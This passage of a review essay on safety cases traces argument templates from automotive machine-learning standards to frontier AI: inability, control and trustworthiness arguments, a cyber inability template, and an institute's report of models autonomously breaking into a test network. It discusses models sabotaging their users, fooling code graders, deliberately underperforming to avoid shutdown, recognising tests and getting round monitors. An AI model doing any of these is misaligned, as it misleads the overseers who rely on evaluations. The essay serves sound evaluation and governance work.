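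If the model fails, the team can collect more data, train again or reconsider the safety requirements. This flexibility is necessary because nobody can be sure beforehand that a model will meet a requirement. But it also lets a team lower the pass mark after seeing the results, which the fixed templates for infusion pumps were meant to prevent. AMLAS requires the team to validate its requirements against the needs of the car, which should stop the team from choosing an easier requirement just because the model can meet it. A cautious team would also collect new verification data after each failure, since the developers may have learned something about the old set.

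The last stage deals with errors that remain. In one example, a detector needs to be right 80% of the time but cannot achieve this on every video frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If a detector were right on 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But consecutive frames look similar, and a detector that misses someone in a dark coat in one frame may miss them in all five. The argument therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster, which the team can get only by running the finished model.

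### Templates for the surrounding system

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, appeared in the same month as AMLAS. It has a set of very high-level claims for the overall argument and templates that cover:

- requirements
- hazard analysis
- a system architecture with a monitor
- sensors
- performance measures for a sensor that uses machine learning
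- adaptation and future changes

Each template covers only part of a safety case, so in that respect they resemble patterns.

AMLAS covers one model from its requirements to its use in the car, with a separate stage for training data. It relies on others to analyse the hazards of the whole system, and Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for that analysis. They also treat later changes as a separate subject, whereas under AMLAS the team must repeat the deployment stage whenever it updates the component. A company building a self-driving car could reasonably use both, with AMLAS supporting the claims about individual models.

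### ISO/PAS 8800 and its revision

In December 2024, the car industry's standards committee at ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). This guidance adapts two existing standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are unsafe because of their limitations even when nothing has broken, such as a working detector that fails to recognise someone in a wheelchair.

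The document says it cannot give detailed requirements for making the risk acceptably low, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. It focuses instead on how to build a safety argument for a particular project. The annexes include an example argument, an analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 and a discussion of identifying software units inside a neural network. Salay and colleagues had questioned whether such units exist in an end-to-end system. In ISO's draft of August 2024, the example argument was a pattern for supervised learning, as in AMLAS.

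Neither the introduction nor the clause headings mention AI elements developed out of context. A supplier would have to start from the SEooC guidance in ISO 26262 and adapt it. The document also leaves hazard analysis to those responsible for the whole vehicle, so the supplier would have to assume the results of that analysis. The document does not cover AI that runs outside the car, for example in a data centre, although ISO says developers can use it as a reference if their own field has no guidance.

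BSI, the British standards body, applied the framework to an object detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025). ISO has since begun to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with a full international standard in several parts, after abandoning a proposed second part of the existing specification in March 2026. It registered the first two parts of the new standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two supporting reports begun in June, one on automotive use cases and one on methods and metrics.

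### Selling a detector without a car

AMLAS starts from a known system, so a supplier who wanted to sell a pedestrian detector to several carmakers would have to assume the contents of the first stage. Several of the guidance's examples could become assumptions of use in the detector's safety manual. The figures here are illustrative:

| Assumption of use | Reason for it | What the carmaker has to do |
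|---|---|---|
| The camera is 1.3 to 1.5 metres above the road | The training photographs came from cameras at that height | Mount the camera there, or test the detector on new photographs |
| The car relies on the detector only in daylight | The supplier trained and tested it in daylight | Measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark |
| The car is in Europe | Crossings and road signs look different elsewhere | Restrict where the system works, or obtain tests from other regions |
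| The car can tolerate an occasional missed detection | The detector has a known error rate | Combine several frames and show that errors rarely persist |

The carmaker would find it harder to judge a mismatch for a detector than for ordinary software. The buyer of the steering lock software could compare the length of an interruption with the software's timing margin. No similar calculation can show what happens to a detector if the camera is 20 centimetres too high, so the carmaker has to take new photographs and test the detector on them.

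Some assumptions are also difficult to state. The supplier needs the car's surroundings to resemble the training photographs in every way that affects the network, but may not know what those ways are. AMLAS suggests statistically monitoring whether the inputs stay close to the training data. This could reveal an unfamiliar scene that the manual doesn't describe, but someone still has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

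A carmaker might also buy a network that another company had trained to recognise images in general, and train it further on photographs of pedestrians. Engineers call this transfer learning, and ISO's 2024 draft includes it in an annex on training measures. AMLAS has no separate procedure for it. The carmaker could write the requirements and carry out verification and deployment for its own car. But only the supplier would know how it had chosen the original data and trained the network, and it would have done both before anyone had set safety requirements for pedestrians. AMLAS lets a team reuse existing data if the team explains why the data are relevant, so the supplier could help by describing its data and tests in a safety manual.

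The supplier's test results would be less useful, because after further training the carmaker would have a different network to verify. Salay and colleagues point out that even a small change to the training data can produce a network with a very different internal structure, which makes it difficult to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

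## 2024 to 2026: argument templates for frontier AI models

A carmaker that retrains a purchased network knows what the network will be used for, but developers train frontier models without a single use in mind. A frontier model can also be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user asks, because the user may want help with an attack. The safety argument depends heavily on how capable the model is, so researchers have prepared different arguments for different levels of capability.

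### Four arguments in order of ability

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four ways to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | The model fails at tasks it would have to manage first |
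| Control | The model cannot cause a catastrophe with the existing safeguards in place | Neither the model nor its users can get round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but consistently behaves as intended | It will go on behaving well in situations that nobody tested |
| Deference | AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are honest, and at least as reliable as human decision-makers |

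Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as models become more powerful. Each could serve as a capability-conditional template, which applies only if the model's abilities fall within a certain range. A developer could outline several before training and choose among them after testing the finished model.

The later arguments are harder to support. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that inability arguments have relatively well-established methods, while the other three lack such methods and have never had a real test. Models will probably also be more dangerous by the time developers need these arguments. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three criteria.

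Even inability is hard to show. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, needs to be about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model. Users can also connect the model to scaffolding, software that lets it use tools or carry out long plans, and no red team will find the best possible scaffolding. The developer therefore has to argue that later improvements in scaffolding will be small, or track them and reassess. The argument must also stay true as the developer modifies the model.

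Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the AI system is unsafe, alongside every safety case. This would give a formal role to the adversary Leveson wanted.

### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues developed an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They drew on Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for autonomous systems, but thought the older safety case literature would not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues, by contrast, want AI researchers to learn more from that literature.

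The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. Goemans and colleagues put no number on acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate such numbers reliably. They divide the claim into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks.

A developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined. The novel branch therefore relies on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline quickly. These commitments to respond don't show that the model lacks any capability. Goemans and colleagues attach two "defeaters", or reasons the claim might fail: harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and the company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it.

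The conventional branch has five main steps:

1. **Choose the risk models.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the energy supply. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, or higher.
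2. **Choose proxy tasks.** Nobody can let a model attack a real power station, so evaluators use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set of exercises covers discovering weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
3. **Set the pass marks.** Ideally, people at each level of skill try the same exercises without the model, and their scores show what each level means.
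4. **Choose the evaluation set-ups.** The model can work alone or with hints from an evaluator, or people can attempt the exercises with its help.
5. **Run the tests and defend the results.** Besides the scores, the developer needs evidence that the evaluators got the best performance they could out of the model, using good prompts, tools and extra training.

Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 4 of 40 exercises and apprentices solve 14. The claim fails if non-experts using the model also solve 14, but it holds if they solve 12, even though the model has tripled their score. A cautious developer might set the limit at 8 to allow for better scaffolding that outsiders could build later. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative limits for similar reasons.

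They also recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI model that cannot enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable an advanced one. This inference is reasonable for people, who usually learn basic skills first, but less certain for AI models, which can fail at simple tasks and succeed at tasks experts find hard.

Other defeaters concern the people doing the testing. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, and some attack methods may be secret for national security reasons. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review and cooperation with governments. They assume a few claims without support, including that they have identified every main reason a test might underestimate a model. Readers can at least see these assumptions in the diagram, unlike the assumption in the Ariane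 5 software.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could use probabilities. If a developer was 95% confident in each of the eight independent claims an argument needed, it could be only 66% confident that all eight were true. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so this wouldn't mean a 34% chance of disaster. But it would be weak support for a risk limit of 0.1%, the figure Clymer and colleagues give as an example.

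### What the developer can settle before training

| Part of the template | What the developer can fix before the model exists | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The attackers, methods and targets, and outside experts' comments on them | Attacks that only this model makes possible |
| Proxy tasks | The exercises and the reasons for choosing them | Whether the exercises are still informative for this model |
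| Pass marks | People's scores and the limits based on them | Nothing, unless the exercises change |
| Evaluation set-ups | The kinds of test and the minimum effort | The prompts, tools and extra training that suit this model |
| Results | The form of the report and the choice of reviewers | The scores, the records of each run and the reviewers' findings |
| Novel attacks | The monitoring, revision and shutdown procedures | Whatever the monitoring finds |

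The developer can prepare most of the argument in advance, but all the evidence about the model goes in the blanks. The published template also leaves the developer to supply the exercises and pass marks. Measuring what people can do without AI is expensive, and volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than criminals.

The pass marks also become outdated faster than those for an infusion pump. A limit on uncontrolled drug flow applies equally to every new pump because patients' bodies do not change. Once all models can solve a set of hacking exercises, the set no longer distinguishes between them, and evaluators need harder exercises and new scores from people.

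### Sketches for abilities no model had

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for ASL-4, a capability level on its own scale that no model had then reached. They addressed sabotage, in which a model deliberately works against the people using it. A model at that level might be capable of sabotage, so an inability argument would not be enough. One sketch concerned interpretability and another concerned training incentives.

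Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. In an interpretability argument, the developer would look for signs of planned sabotage in the model's internal activity, rather than judging the model only by its behavior. In the incentives argument, the developer would examine the model's training and argue that nothing in it was likely to teach sabotage. This argument would have to account for unintended rewards. For example, if a program grades a model's code and the model finds a way to fool the grader, training may reward the deception.

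The sketches also describe a way to check the tests. A red team trains a model to misbehave in a particular situation and tries to keep the tests from detecting it. If the tests catch most of these models, the developer has some reason to trust the tests. A model that developed bad aims on its own might still differ internally from one trained to have them.

These arguments leave much more unresolved than the cyber template does. Evaluators already knew how to run hacking exercises, even if they did not know the scores, but researchers first had to develop methods to produce the evidence for the sketches. Anthropic acknowledged that none of the three fully addressed the risk of sabotage. Like Kelly's preliminary safety case for car brakes, the sketches were useful mainly because they showed what the company would need to establish.

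### A general set of templates and patterns

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues aimed to provide safety case parts that developers could use for many kinds of AI system. They reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases did not define how safe was safe enough, and many set no standards for the quality of their evidence. At most a tenth of the studies connected safety claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues therefore require users of their template to state any limits or comparisons the argument relies on, the standards for its evidence, and the changes that would make a new check necessary.

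They classify the parts of a safety case in three taxonomies, covering claims, arguments and evidence. A claim can assert that a system is safe outright, safe compared with something else, safe under certain conditions, or safe because it cannot do certain things. The argument taxonomy separates, for example, arguments that compare a system with an older one from arguments that explain why a failure happened and how engineers fixed it. The evidence taxonomy has seven families, including tests, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and records from real use.

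Lee and colleagues' classification could mislead developers because it counts a model's trained refusal to do harmful things as an intrinsic limit on its capability. Goemans and colleagues use "inability" to mean that the model could not do something even without safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a clever prompt or a little extra training may overcome the refusal. Developers who use both schemes would have to distinguish trained refusal from inability.

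The four patterns combine claims, arguments and evidence for problems that come up repeatedly:

| Pattern | Problem | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Nobody can list all the hazards before testing the system | The system is safe for certain tasks under certain controls |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | There are no agreed right answers to test against | The system is at least as safe as the person or system it replaces |
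| Continuous evolution | Its developers keep changing the system | The system is still acceptably safe after this update |
| Threshold comparator | Several limits apply, and they may conflict | The system meets the stated limits |

The discovery-driven pattern comes closest to handling a model whose abilities are still unknown. A team can set the permitted tasks, the controls and the maximum acceptable rate of harm in advance. For each hazard found in testing, the team then explains the cause, describes the correction and reports the rate of harm measured afterwards. The pattern requires complete test coverage but includes no rule for deciding when testers have found enough hazards.

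### A trial on government tenders

Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for judging companies' bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid and settle any disagreement. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. It received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt but was not trained on past decisions. Such training might have made it agree with human reviewers for the wrong reasons.

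Nobody could say what the correct scores were, so the claim was that a person working with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. The researchers tested this on 200 synthetic tenders. Two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and a human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The marginal risk, meaning the new process's risk minus the old one's, was therefore

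2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse. But if the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender, which is not evidence that the AI improved anything.

Another problem is that the acceptance limit does not fit the claim that the new process is at least as reliable as the old one. Lee and colleagues set the limit at 5% and compare it with the new process's inconsistency of 2.8%. Under that rule, a process with an inconsistency of 4.9% would also pass, although it would be clearly worse than two people. If the limit applied to the difference instead, an inconsistency of 8% would be acceptable. A reviewer who saw the limit before the trial could have pointed this out.

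Agreement also does little to show that decisions are right, because the AI and the person could share a bias. Synthetic tenders leave out the behaviour of real bidders, who might learn to write for the AI reviewer. The case study shows how a team would fill in the pattern, but it is weak evidence that this particular system was safe to use. The old process provided a natural comparison for this fairly ordinary office task, but a developer worried about a model's ability to attack computer networks has no equivalent baseline.

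### Zero Energy and the end of an argument

By the end of 2026, the inability argument for cyberattacks no longer held for the strongest models. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier tests, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

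Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted.

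| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

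The test favoured the models in three ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that any customer could use the public version to break into a well-run company.

These caveats do much less to defend an inability argument. Inability means that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards, so the test should be run with the safeguards off. The missing security team and the setup error matter more, but many real organisations also have nobody watching their networks at night, and some have setup errors of their own. The developer has to show that the model cannot help with even the easiest serious attacks, and could hardly do so for a model that had just broken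 into a hardened network in all 12 attempts.

The costs support the same conclusion. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took less than a day, well within the $1,000 and several weeks available to the technical non-expert in Goemans and colleagues' template. The institute did not test non-experts, and its network belonged to a fictional company rather than a power supplier. But a model that needs no human help can make up for most of its user's lack of knowledge.

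OpenAI had already stopped relying on inability for these models. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out this level. An inability claim requires the developer to rule the ability out, so OpenAI could not make one at that level. Constantin reports that the institute later judged that its results supported the Critical rating for both models.

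GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows how the template could mislead in the other direction. The template concerns the easiest dangerous attacks, and failing the hardest test is weak evidence about those. Yet a developer could have chosen Zero Energy as the proxy task and used the score of zero to argue that the model was safe. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) in a test suite based on real systems, while GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one step below Critical.

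The template's structure held up better than its conclusion. Anyone who filled it in honestly for GPT-6.2 Astra would have found that the argument did not apply and that OpenAI needed a different one, probably a control argument. OpenAI would have had little time to write it, because the institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November and the model launched within about a week.

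Developers may not be able to make a control argument for every model. If users can download a model and run it themselves, they can remove its safeguards, so its developer relies much more on inability arguments. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, graded from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. These tasks are much narrower than attacking a whole network, so the gap could be longer for attacks like the one on Zero Energy. The institute also allowed only five attempts per task and limited how much text the model could process in each, and an attacker with more money could exceed both limits.

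### When the model may recognise the test

An inability argument relies on a model failing tests, but a model can fail at tasks it is able to do. Goemans and colleagues include the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly, for instance to avoid being shut down. In 2024 they regarded sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

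A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell a test from real use. Signs that it recognized a test, such as a remark in its written reasoning that the network looks artificial, remove one reason for assuming that it would perform equally well elsewhere. They do not prove that it held back, since it may have noticed the test and tried its best anyway.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30% suspicion that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability solves the test 90% of the time, and a model without it never does. If the model fails, the reviewer's suspicion should fall to about 4%:

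(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose. It would then fail 55% of the time, and the same result would leave the reviewer with a suspicion of about 19%:

(0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7) ≈ 0.19

Success is different because a model can break into a network only if it has the ability. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had known throughout that Zero Energy was a test, its 12 successes would still show what it can do. A model's recognition of a test therefore weakens evidence that the model is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous.

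Evaluators can respond by training the model further on worked solutions to the exercises, which makes it harder for a capable model to keep failing. Goemans and colleagues regard this as useful but not conclusive, because the solutions may not suit the way the model works, or the model may not apply what it learned to new exercises. Evaluators can also compare the model's score with the trend for earlier and smaller models, since a score far below the trend would be suspicious. They could compare runs in which the model comments on being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although this misses a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

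Sandbagging could undermine even a safety case that deals only with human misuse, though Goemans and colleagues consider it less relevant there. If a model underperformed for evaluators and then worked normally for a customer, the misuse argument would rest on a score that understated what the customer could get from the model.

### From one model's report to the next

Developers have started to publish risk reports on actual models, which better show how much of an argument can be reused from one model to the next. Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4, although its policy did not yet require one. Under that policy, once a model passes a stated capability threshold, the company must identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already published its sketches but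 had never prepared a complete case of this kind.

Writing a safety case for a real deployment took much more work than the sketches might suggest. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report covering nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. It also revealed critical constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed. An argument template can list the safeguards that a company ought to have, but somebody then has to ask each team what it actually does, which was not done with the aircraft's crews and mechanics for the Nimrod safety case.

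Bowman also found that the usual approach, with separate arguments about capability, alignment and control, was inadequate for current models. Without monitoring, these models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". This complicates the sequence in Clymer and colleagues' plan. A model may become too capable for a simple inability argument before its developer has strong enough controls or evidence of good behaviour to rely on instead, so a safety case may have to combine partial arguments of several kinds for each pathway. Clymer and colleagues allowed for combinations, but a developer who prepared one template for each level of ability would still have to work out how the arguments support each other.

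Anthropic has committed to producing similar reports. If each took six months, the company would often release another model before finishing, so it has a strong reason to reuse material from earlier reports. The nine pathways are good candidates because they describe ways of causing harm rather than one model's scores. The descriptions of safeguards might also be reusable, provided someone confirms that the teams still operate those safeguards. A conclusion that Claude Opus 4 could not do something would need retesting for a more capable successor.

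OpenAI's material on GPT-6 Astra gives a clearer picture of what one company carried over and what it checked again:

| Part of the argument | What OpenAI or its testers carried over | What they did for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level of cyber ability | The High and Critical levels | Concluded that they could not rule out Critical |
| Hacking tests | Test suites that Irregular also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol | Ran the suites on the new model and compared the scores |
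| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing | Checked that the old ones no longer worked and searched for new ones |
| Alignment | The older model as a point of comparison | Used a new suite of tests |

The jailbreak tests show why both old and new checks are necessary. OpenAI uses old jailbreaks as regression tests to check whether a change has brought back a fault it had already fixed. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks nobody has found yet, so the company also ran new automated attacks. For a similar reason, the developers of AMLAS kept verification photographs away from the people building a pedestrian detector.

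Reusing a threshold is safer than reusing a result, for the same reason that it is safer to fix an infusion pump's limits in advance. But a threshold helps only if the tests can still show whether a model is above or below it. Zero Energy could distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, but it could not show how much more GPT-6.2 Astra might be able to do, only that the newer model succeeded faster and for less money.

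## 2026: do the precedents apply to a model whose abilities are unknown?

AI researchers often justify writing safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues at York argue that this justification works only if AI researchers adopt the methods as well as the term. They accept that all the AI papers they surveyed draw on the older work in some form, but think the papers omit some of its most important parts.

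### Decisions made during development

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on whether to release a finished model. They want the argument to cover earlier choices too, such as leaving information about weapons out of the training data. Before anyone builds a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether its design would hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument about two hazards, a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and after release.

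The researchers they criticise mostly agree. Goemans and colleagues state in a footnote that assurance before deployment matters, and they expect later safety cases to help developers decide whether to start or continue training. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to the same decision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as covering a "training or deployment context". *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, gives the example of engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank. The engineers could consult a safety case that the company updates throughout development.

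These are mostly statements of intent, and the cyber template still starts with a finished model. A better defence of starting there is that the template claims the model cannot do something, and the most direct evidence for that is a test of the model itself. Careful development would not make the claim true of a model that can break into networks. This defence works only for claims of inability, because a developer who argues that a capable model will behave well cannot test every situation. How the company trained the model then becomes an important part of the evidence, so York's criticism applies with more force to the arguments that developers of the strongest models now need.

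Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for separate components, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect each other. This objection is weaker, because avionics engineers split safety cases into modules and wrote further modules about the interactions between them, and AI developers could do the same.

### The claim about novel cyberattacks

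Feakins and colleagues at York single out claim C2.2 in the cyber template, which is about novel attacks. The evidence for it consists of monitoring and procedures for revising the safety case and withdrawing the model, and they object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim.

The template's notation allows evidence to be placed directly under a claim, and Goemans and colleagues explain in the text why they rely on monitoring and response. But they also tell authors to break a claim down until it is specific enough for evidence to support it. C2.2 is still very broad, and it could be false even if the monitoring and the procedures were all excellent.

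The missing argument would be about time. Suppose monitoring takes ten days to detect a new kind of attack, and the developer needs another day to decide how to respond and withdraw the model. The developer then has to argue that attackers could not do an unacceptable amount of damage in those 11 days. Engineers made a similar argument for the robot arm when they compared its stopping time with the warning time the scanner gave. Goemans and colleagues list the risk of responding too slowly as a defeater, but leave whoever fills in the template to address it.

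### Templates that become rules

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators publish guidelines for assessing safety cases and then turn them into "hard standards". Their summary adds "where appropriate", while the detailed recommendation says "to the greatest extent possible". Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases are not templates to turn into rules, since regulators adopted them to get away from rigid rules.

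The case for hard standards is that they are more objective and make companies easier to hold to account. Aviation has many, such as a required accuracy for navigation systems. Clymer and colleagues want each standard to come with its justification. Their example is Anthropic's commitment to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The justification is that a model is probably safe if it cannot do this, or if the company has secured the weights and monitors the model well enough. With this reasoning on record, a regulator could notice when the rule no longer made sense, for example because a model could do serious damage without copying itself.

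The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both see a role for standards. Feakins and colleagues would welcome AI standards comparable to the integrity levels in ISO 26262, and the McMaster researchers had proposed using product templates as standards years earlier. For AI, the greater danger is that a rule goes out of date within months. The example in *Safety cases for frontier AI* addresses this with a safety case that expires. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer needs a new safety case.

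York also criticises Clymer and colleagues' proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That decision is little evidence against the proposal, since the risk cases the ministry considered were meant to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and add a second document by outside experts, followed by several rounds of debate in front of the decision-makers.

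### Would a safety case change anything?

Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, has a more basic doubt. Writing safety cases invites confirmation bias, and Greenblatt thinks this would be worse at an AI company because there would be pressure to make the company look good, and the company very probably wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good safety case.

Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out, but it need not conclude how high the risk is. Anthropic has begun to publish reports of this general kind. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, the first is 104 pages long and organised by type of catastrophe.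 The commentary recommends adding a section on "Risks Not Considered", which would be just as useful in a template.

Greenblatt raises the objection that a risk report shifts the burden of proof away from the developer. If evidence is scarce, a company's failure to show that its model is safe sounds like a reason to pause, while the lack of proof that the model is dangerous sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with the developer, and wants companies to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. A template published before training would not make a company stop, but it could help outsiders see which blanks the company had promised to fill and ask about any that stayed empty.

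In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues worry that safety cases encourage companies to test too little, because on one view a developer can stop testing once it has a single convincing argument. They argue that companies should test every model with and without its safeguards, because the results also help companies plan for the next model. Feakins and colleagues call the view that testing can stop a straw man, since engineers keep reviewing a safety case until the system goes out of service. They also treat that view as a reading of a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard, which is a little unfair because Bowen and colleagues cite the standard only for its definition.

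Whatever the standard requires, the worry applies to a set of templates arranged by ability. A developer who can fill in the inability template has no immediate need to find out whether the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024 and a set of chemistry questions, 39 of which were dangerous requests:

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
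|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If the limit for inability were 80% accuracy, all four models would pass, and a developer who stopped there would not learn that GPT-4o's safeguards were weak. If the limit were 60%, GPT-4o and o1 would both fail, but only o1's safeguards would be strong enough to support a safety argument. Both limits are illustrative and the set of requests is small. Still, a company that doesn't test its safeguards until the inability argument fails may have only days left before a launch.

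### The unknown part is the model

None of these critics discusses the safety element out of context, although it seems a natural precedent for an argument written early. The comparison has an important flaw, because the supplier has to guess about the car, while the AI developer has to guess about the model but can choose many of the conditions of its release. The supplier promises that the part will behave in a certain way if the car meets certain assumptions, whereas the developer's promise is closer to a commitment to release the model in a certain way if it turns out to have certain properties.

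A developer can test much of the second kind of promise early on an existing model, for example by measuring how quickly staff can take it offline. The developer can also influence the new model's abilities through its choice of training data, and earlier models give some idea of what to expect.

The precedents are hard to apply because the model's abilities affect how well the safeguards around it work. A more capable model might get round a monitor that caught all of its predecessor's mistakes, whereas a more powerful brake controller does not learn to fool the car's speed sensor. An unexpected jump in ability can therefore undermine assumptions about safeguards that the developer thought it had checked. The developer also has limited control over the conditions in which the model is used. Customers will connect it to tools the developer never considered, and if the developer publishes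 the weights, it can no longer choose those conditions.

Companies that build products on another company's model are in a position much more like a carmaker's. But Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change the model without notice. A carmaker does not have this problem with the chips already in its cars.

| Method | What its author assumes | Who checks | Is the checker independent? | What people can change after a mismatch |
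|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety element out of context | The safety requirements and the design of the car around the part | The buyer | Independent of the supplier, but it wants to sell the car | The car, the part or the choice of part |
| Weak contract | Properties of the machine, such as a sensor's accuracy | A program, using figures from the machine's engineers | Not of the machine's manufacturer | The machine or the contract; they can also do without the guarantee if it is not needed for safety |
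| Conditional certificate | What other systems guarantee, and facts known only during operation | The connected machines, under conditions that experts approved earlier | The approval may come from an outside body; the later checks depend on the manufacturers' software | The machines switch to a lesser guarantee or stop |
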